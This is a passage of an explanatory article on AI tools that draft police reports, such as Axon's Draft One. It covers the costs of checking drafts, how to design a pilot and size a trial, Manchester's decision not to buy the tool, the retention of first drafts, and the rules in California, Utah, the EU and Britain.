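An officer who spends two hours at a scene where little happens may need only half a page to describe it. Checking an AI draft against the recording at double speed would take an hour, far longer than writing the half page. But a ten-minute interview full of names, dates and accusations might take 40 minutes to write up by hand and only 5 to replay at that speed, so AI could save time on that report even with a thorough check.

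The objection is also weak when officers would watch the footage anyway, which is more likely after a serious incident. It doesn't apply to officers who write so slowly that correcting a draft is much faster. One Hertfordshire officer reported this, although the tool seemed to add time overall.

For minor reports, a department might reasonably accept less checking. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and a 20-minute comparison catches 80% of them. The cost of each error caught is then:

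20 ÷ (0.05 × 0.80) = 500 minutes

That is more than eight hours of police time. If a better tool makes serious errors in only 0.5% of drafts, the time rises to about 83 hours. Few chiefs would spend that long correcting reports of lost bicycles, but it may be worthwhile where an error could send someone to jail. Draft One excludes felonies and arrests by default, which rules out many of those cases. A department that changes this setting should give officers time to check the recording, even if the tool then saves no time.

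## Testing tools, keeping records and legal duties

A chief needs to know how much time the tool saves and how many errors reach signed reports before deciding how much checking to pay for. On the RTI International podcast, Quinn and Adams recommended finding this out through a limited pilot before signing a contract.

### Designing a pilot

The department first has to choose a goal it can measure. Without one chosen in advance, someone will always be able to point to something that improved. Adams described an agency that was more concerned about the overtime it paid for report writing than about writing time. That agency could use its payroll records instead of timing reports. If a department wants sergeants to send back fewer reports, it can count the ones they send back.

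The pilot also needs a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random. If the department plans to give everyone the tool eventually, it can draw lots to decide who gets it first and compare the early group with those still waiting. It should do this before officers come to depend on the tool, because METR found that many developers would no longer work without AI.

Timestamps should cover all the time an officer spends on a report, including corrections after a sergeant returns it, but not time spent on other tasks. To measure quality, experienced readers should score copies with any AI disclosure removed, so that they don't know which reports involved AI. Reviewers should also compare a smaller random sample of reports with the recordings, because readers without the recording can judge only whether a report seems accurate.

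The department should also write down beforehand what result would lead it to buy the tool, and test again after major updates. Adams suggested revisiting the decision after six months or a year, and again after two years. By then it may be hard to find officers willing to give up the tool, but the department could randomly assign the old and new versions if the vendor keeps both running.

### How many reports a trial needs

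For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of reports needed in each group is roughly:

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest saving worth detecting)²

The 15.7 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm when the tool makes no difference and an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real. Adams and colleagues planned for a mean of 54.6 minutes, a standard deviation of 47.2 and a saving of 10 minutes. The formula gives 15.7 × (47.2 ÷ 10)², or about 350 reports. Their software used a slightly more exact method and gave 351.

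The number of reports needed depends on how large the saving is compared with the ordinary variation between reports, not on the mean. The formula squares both, so halving the saving to be detected quadruples the number of reports.

| Standard deviation | Reports per group to detect 10 minutes | Reports per group to detect 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 36.3 minutes (trial reports under four hours) | 207 | 828 |
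| 47.2 minutes (planned) | 350 | 1,400 |
| 518.8 minutes (all trial reports) | 42,300 | 169,000 |

Manchester's officers submitted about 126 reports a week during the trial. At that rate, the planned trial would take five to six weeks, but with the variation the researchers actually found, it would take about 13 years.

The historical figures were close to those for trial reports finished within four hours, so the department's records may already have left out reports that stayed open for days. A department planning a trial should ask for the raw times, including implausible ones, and decide in advance how to treat them. Using the logarithm of each time would have helped in Manchester. With the variation found in the trial, about 280 reports per group would then be enough to detect a 20% time saving, and about 1,240 for a 10% saving.

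Even these numbers are too low if each officer writes several reports, because the planning calculation treated every report as independent. When officers write m reports each, and a share ρ of the variation is between officers, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In Manchester, m was about 9, and ρ was about 0.1 after the researchers reduced the influence of the longest times. This gives a factor of 1.8, which raises the 351 reports needed per group to about 630. At nine reports per officer, each group would need 70 officers, but Manchester's groups had 42 and 43. Randomly assigning each report, instead of each officer, avoids most of this problem because every officer then contributes reports to both groups.

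A department with 20 officers who each write six or seven reports a month would need more than five months to collect even the original 702 reports. It would do better to pool its reports with those of neighbouring departments. Adams said that every region of the United States has someone who could run such an evaluation.

### Why Manchester did not buy Draft One

Adams said on the podcast that Manchester had roughly $2.5 million a year left after paying its staff. Axon quoted over $500,000 for its full software suite, including Draft One. The suite would have used 23% of the remaining budget, and Draft One alone about 11%. After the trial, the department decided not to deploy Draft One.

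Adams gave these figures from memory and did not say how many years the quotes covered. If 11% was the cost for one year, that is about $275,000. If an officer's time again costs $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute, Draft One would have to save 275,000 minutes a year to cover its cost, which is 92 minutes a month for each of the department's 249 officers. If they all wrote six or seven reports a month, as the patrol officers in the trial did, that would be about 14 minutes per report.

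A department could adopt this rule before a trial:

- Buy if the whole confidence interval lies above the break-even saving.
- Don't buy if the whole interval lies below it.
- Otherwise, extend the trial or negotiate a lower price.

The logged analysis of Manchester's trial was consistent with a saving of at most about nine minutes on a typical report, so under this rule the department would not buy the tool. It would only have to show that the tool was very unlikely to save enough time, even if it might save some. The trial's average is the right figure to use here even if officers often left the tool unused, because the department would pay for access either way.

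The rule counts only time. A chief who also values easier work or fewer returned reports can include them, but should decide how much each counts before seeing the results. Otherwise, the chief may be tempted to redefine the goal as morale after a disappointing trial.

### What to ask officers

Surveys are still the best way to find out whether officers like a tool, whether it makes the work less tiring, and which parts are awkward to use. A tool that takes as long as writing by hand but leaves officers less exhausted may help a department keep its staff.

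Officers can also report specific errors for the vendor to investigate, such as the wrong names and licence plates in Techdirt's account of Form One. Asking officers "What did you have to correct?" is therefore more useful than asking "How many minutes did you save?" A survey still can't provide an error rate, because officers can't report errors they didn't notice.

Axon already asks officers some of these questions. When an officer discards a draft, its Draft One software displays a short survey about the reason, and Axon uses the answers to improve the product. A department running a pilot should ask Axon for a copy of the answers, since discarded drafts take up officers' time but never appear in a sample of finished reports.

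### Why the first draft matters

In May 2025, a health worker told California legislators that an AI scribe had described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. If a similar mistake turned up in a signed police report, an investigator could usually tell from the first draft whether the software invented it and the officer missed it, or the officer added it.

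Keeping first drafts also lets a department measure how well its officers check them. Suppose reviewers compare 100 AI-assisted reports with the recordings and find 25 errors. If they also have the first drafts, they might find that the software made 50 errors, and that officers corrected 30 of them (60%) and added 5 of their own. Without the drafts, if the number of errors rose the next year, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the software had got worse or the officers had become careless.

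The amount of editing alone wouldn't show this, since an officer who changes very little may simply have found little wrong.

In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once an officer had copied the text into another company's records system and closed the window, the draft was gone. An Axon product manager had said on video that this was deliberate because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". People often say "yeah" only to show that they are listening. EFF pointed out that software could turn this into agreement or even a confession, and that the missing draft might reveal the error.

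EFF also found that some departments couldn't identify which of their reports involved AI. Lafayette's police said they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which required a disclosure in every such report, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 in about four months. Axon kept track of which reports used the product and was able to export the list for police in Frederick, Colorado.

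Axon replied in a statement to Ars Technica that Draft One followed normal police practice, in which departments keep only the final, approved report (Belanger, 2025, *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). The company said a permanent log had recorded every use of the tool since its launch, and that departments could now export usage reports for each officer.

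The company's comparison with normal practice is reasonable for an officer's own edits, since nobody keeps every version of a report typed by hand, but it is much weaker for the AI's draft. EFF argued that the draft is a separate record made by a separate party, and deleting it removes the only evidence of what the software wrote.

Axon has since changed the product. Its May 2026 guide describes a usage report covering all officers and a setting that keeps the original draft. The setting was planned for release in December 2025. The logs can also show when an officer requests a draft for an incident type the department has blocked, then changes the type to get around the block.

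The retention setting is off by default, and when turned on, it saves only the unedited draft. The software doesn't store the details that officers type or dictate before it writes the draft, although the log shows whether they provided any. If a saved draft contains a false statement that isn't in the recording, a reviewer may therefore be unable to tell whether it came from the officer or the model.

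### California and Utah

At the end of 2025, EFF counted two states with laws on AI-written police reports. The first was the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, which took effect on 7 May 2025. It requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI that specifies which tools staff may use and for what. Any report written wholly or partly with generative AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy.

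California's SB 524, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires much more record-keeping. According to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), each AI-assisted report must name the program and state that the officer used AI. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are "true and correct". For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first draft and a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI worked from.

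The law's sponsor, the California Public Defenders Association, had assured legislators that Draft One could already do everything the bill required, but it did not save the first draft. After the bill became law, EFF wrote that Axon would have to change its product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon introduced its retention setting in response to such laws, which made Draft One easier to audit.

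Departments can still break the law by choosing the wrong settings. Axon's software can delete a draft automatically when the department deletes the recording it was based on, but California requires departments to keep the draft as long as the report. In its guide, Axon warns departments not to use automatic deletion if they keep reports longer than recordings.

Neither state requires anyone to find out whether the tool works. Both laws treat the officer's signature as proof of review. According to a California Senate press release, SB 524 improves the accuracy and transparency of reports. It might improve accuracy indirectly, if officers read more carefully because they know someone could compare the two versions. But the law doesn't require anyone to make that comparison, and it sets no limit on errors.

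California's legislators knew about the Manchester trial. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July, notes that the trial found no measurable time saving. The analysis proposed amendments that would have required a record of everyone who changed a report, but the final law requires only the name of the person who used the AI.

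The two laws also differ in which tools they cover. Utah's applies to any generative AI, so it covers pasting typed notes into a chatbot. California's applies to software that drafts narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Reports that a chatbot drafts from typed notes appear to fall outside it, even though they could contain just as many invented details.

Utah considered going further in 2026. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish which safeguards their software offered, such as inserted errors or a minimum amount of editing, and whether officers could turn them off. The summary of a later version from the Utah Legislature mentions publishing only the agency's AI policy. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the Senate passed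 the bill 28–0, but the House killed it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause.

### Prosecutors, Europe and Britain

Prosecutors can restrict these tools without a new law. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that they would not accept narratives written with AI assistance, but that they might reconsider as the technology improved. Prosecutors in Santa Clara County, California, only suggested that police disclose AI use in each report. Quinn advised departments to consult prosecutors before a pilot, since a tool that saves time is no use if nobody will take the resulting cases to court.

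A ban like King County's avoids AI errors only if officers obey it. In the blind test by Adams and colleagues, experienced supervisors couldn't recognise AI-assisted reports, and prosecutors probably couldn't either. Prosecutors who adopt a ban also give up any benefit from better software, so they should say what evidence would persuade them to lift it.

The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it, understand the systems' limits and override them. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must state in the instructions. This accuracy requirement comes closer to a performance test than either American law, but a developer's accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the system's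 errors a tired officer will miss.

The Act may not cover report-drafting tools. Its list of high-risk police uses includes software for judging the reliability of evidence, but doesn't mention writing reports. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for police and similar uses until as late as December 2027, so a European force should check the current timetable before relying on them.

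British police have guidance on AI but no dedicated law. The National Police Chiefs' Council's 2023 *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* commits forces to principles such as transparency, accountability and robustness. It sets no minimum saving or maximum error rate. British forces also have general duties to disclose evidence, so the Hertfordshire evaluators expected each AI-assisted statement to create more paperwork.

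| Rule | Main requirement | Does it test performance? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 524 | Label, signature, first draft and usage record | No, but it preserves material for a test |
| Utah, SB 180 | Policy, label and certification | No |
| Utah, 2026 bill as introduced (failed) | Publication of safeguard settings | No, but it would have shown which safeguards were on |
| King County prosecutors | No AI-assisted narratives | No |
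| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Human oversight and declared accuracy | Partly: the system's accuracy, not the officer's checking |
| British policing covenant | General principles | No fixed test |

Labels and signatures still have some value. As Palm Beach found, a label makes AI-assisted reports searchable, so researchers can sample them. Defence lawyers who see the label also know to compare the report with the recording. Policies can change behaviour too. Adams pointed out that American officers followed new rules on drunk driving and domestic violence even when they disagreed with them. In March 2023, none of the police executives in his FBI National Academy classes worked for an agency with a policy on language models, but by the time of the podcast, about half did.

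### The case for lighter rules

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed SB 524. It argued that a warning on every page would make reports look unreliable even when AI had barely contributed to them, and that defence lawyers would exploit this. It also feared that supervisors would treat honest record-keeping mistakes as misconduct.

The worry about stigma is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving readers the same reports with and without the label. California's final law softened the requirement slightly by letting agencies put the disclosure in the body of the report instead of on every page. It also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to present every difference between the draft and the final report as a change in the officer's story.

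The association also complained about the cost of storage, training and staff time. Storage is the weakest of these objections, because an 800-word draft takes up about 5 kilobytes and 100,000 of them would fit on the cheapest memory stick. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) estimates that the law might cost the state's roughly 600 agencies more than $150,000 in total, or about $250 each. That estimate covers policies and software, but may leave out the time that police and prosecutors will spend finding, listing and arguing about drafts in court, which is harder to predict.

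By September 2025, the association and the California Police Chiefs Association were no longer listed as registered opponents, although two sheriffs' offices were. Most agencies apparently found the remaining costs tolerable, or at least not worth opposing publicly.

A legal duty to test every tool would be a much heavier burden. A department with 20 officers can't run a useful trial alone, and 600 agencies shouldn't each have to repeat the same one. It would be cheaper for a state to require one independent trial of each major version of a product and publish the results. A small department could then rely on that trial and check its own officers' work by comparing 30 randomly chosen reports with the recordings, which would take ten hours at 20 minutes per report.
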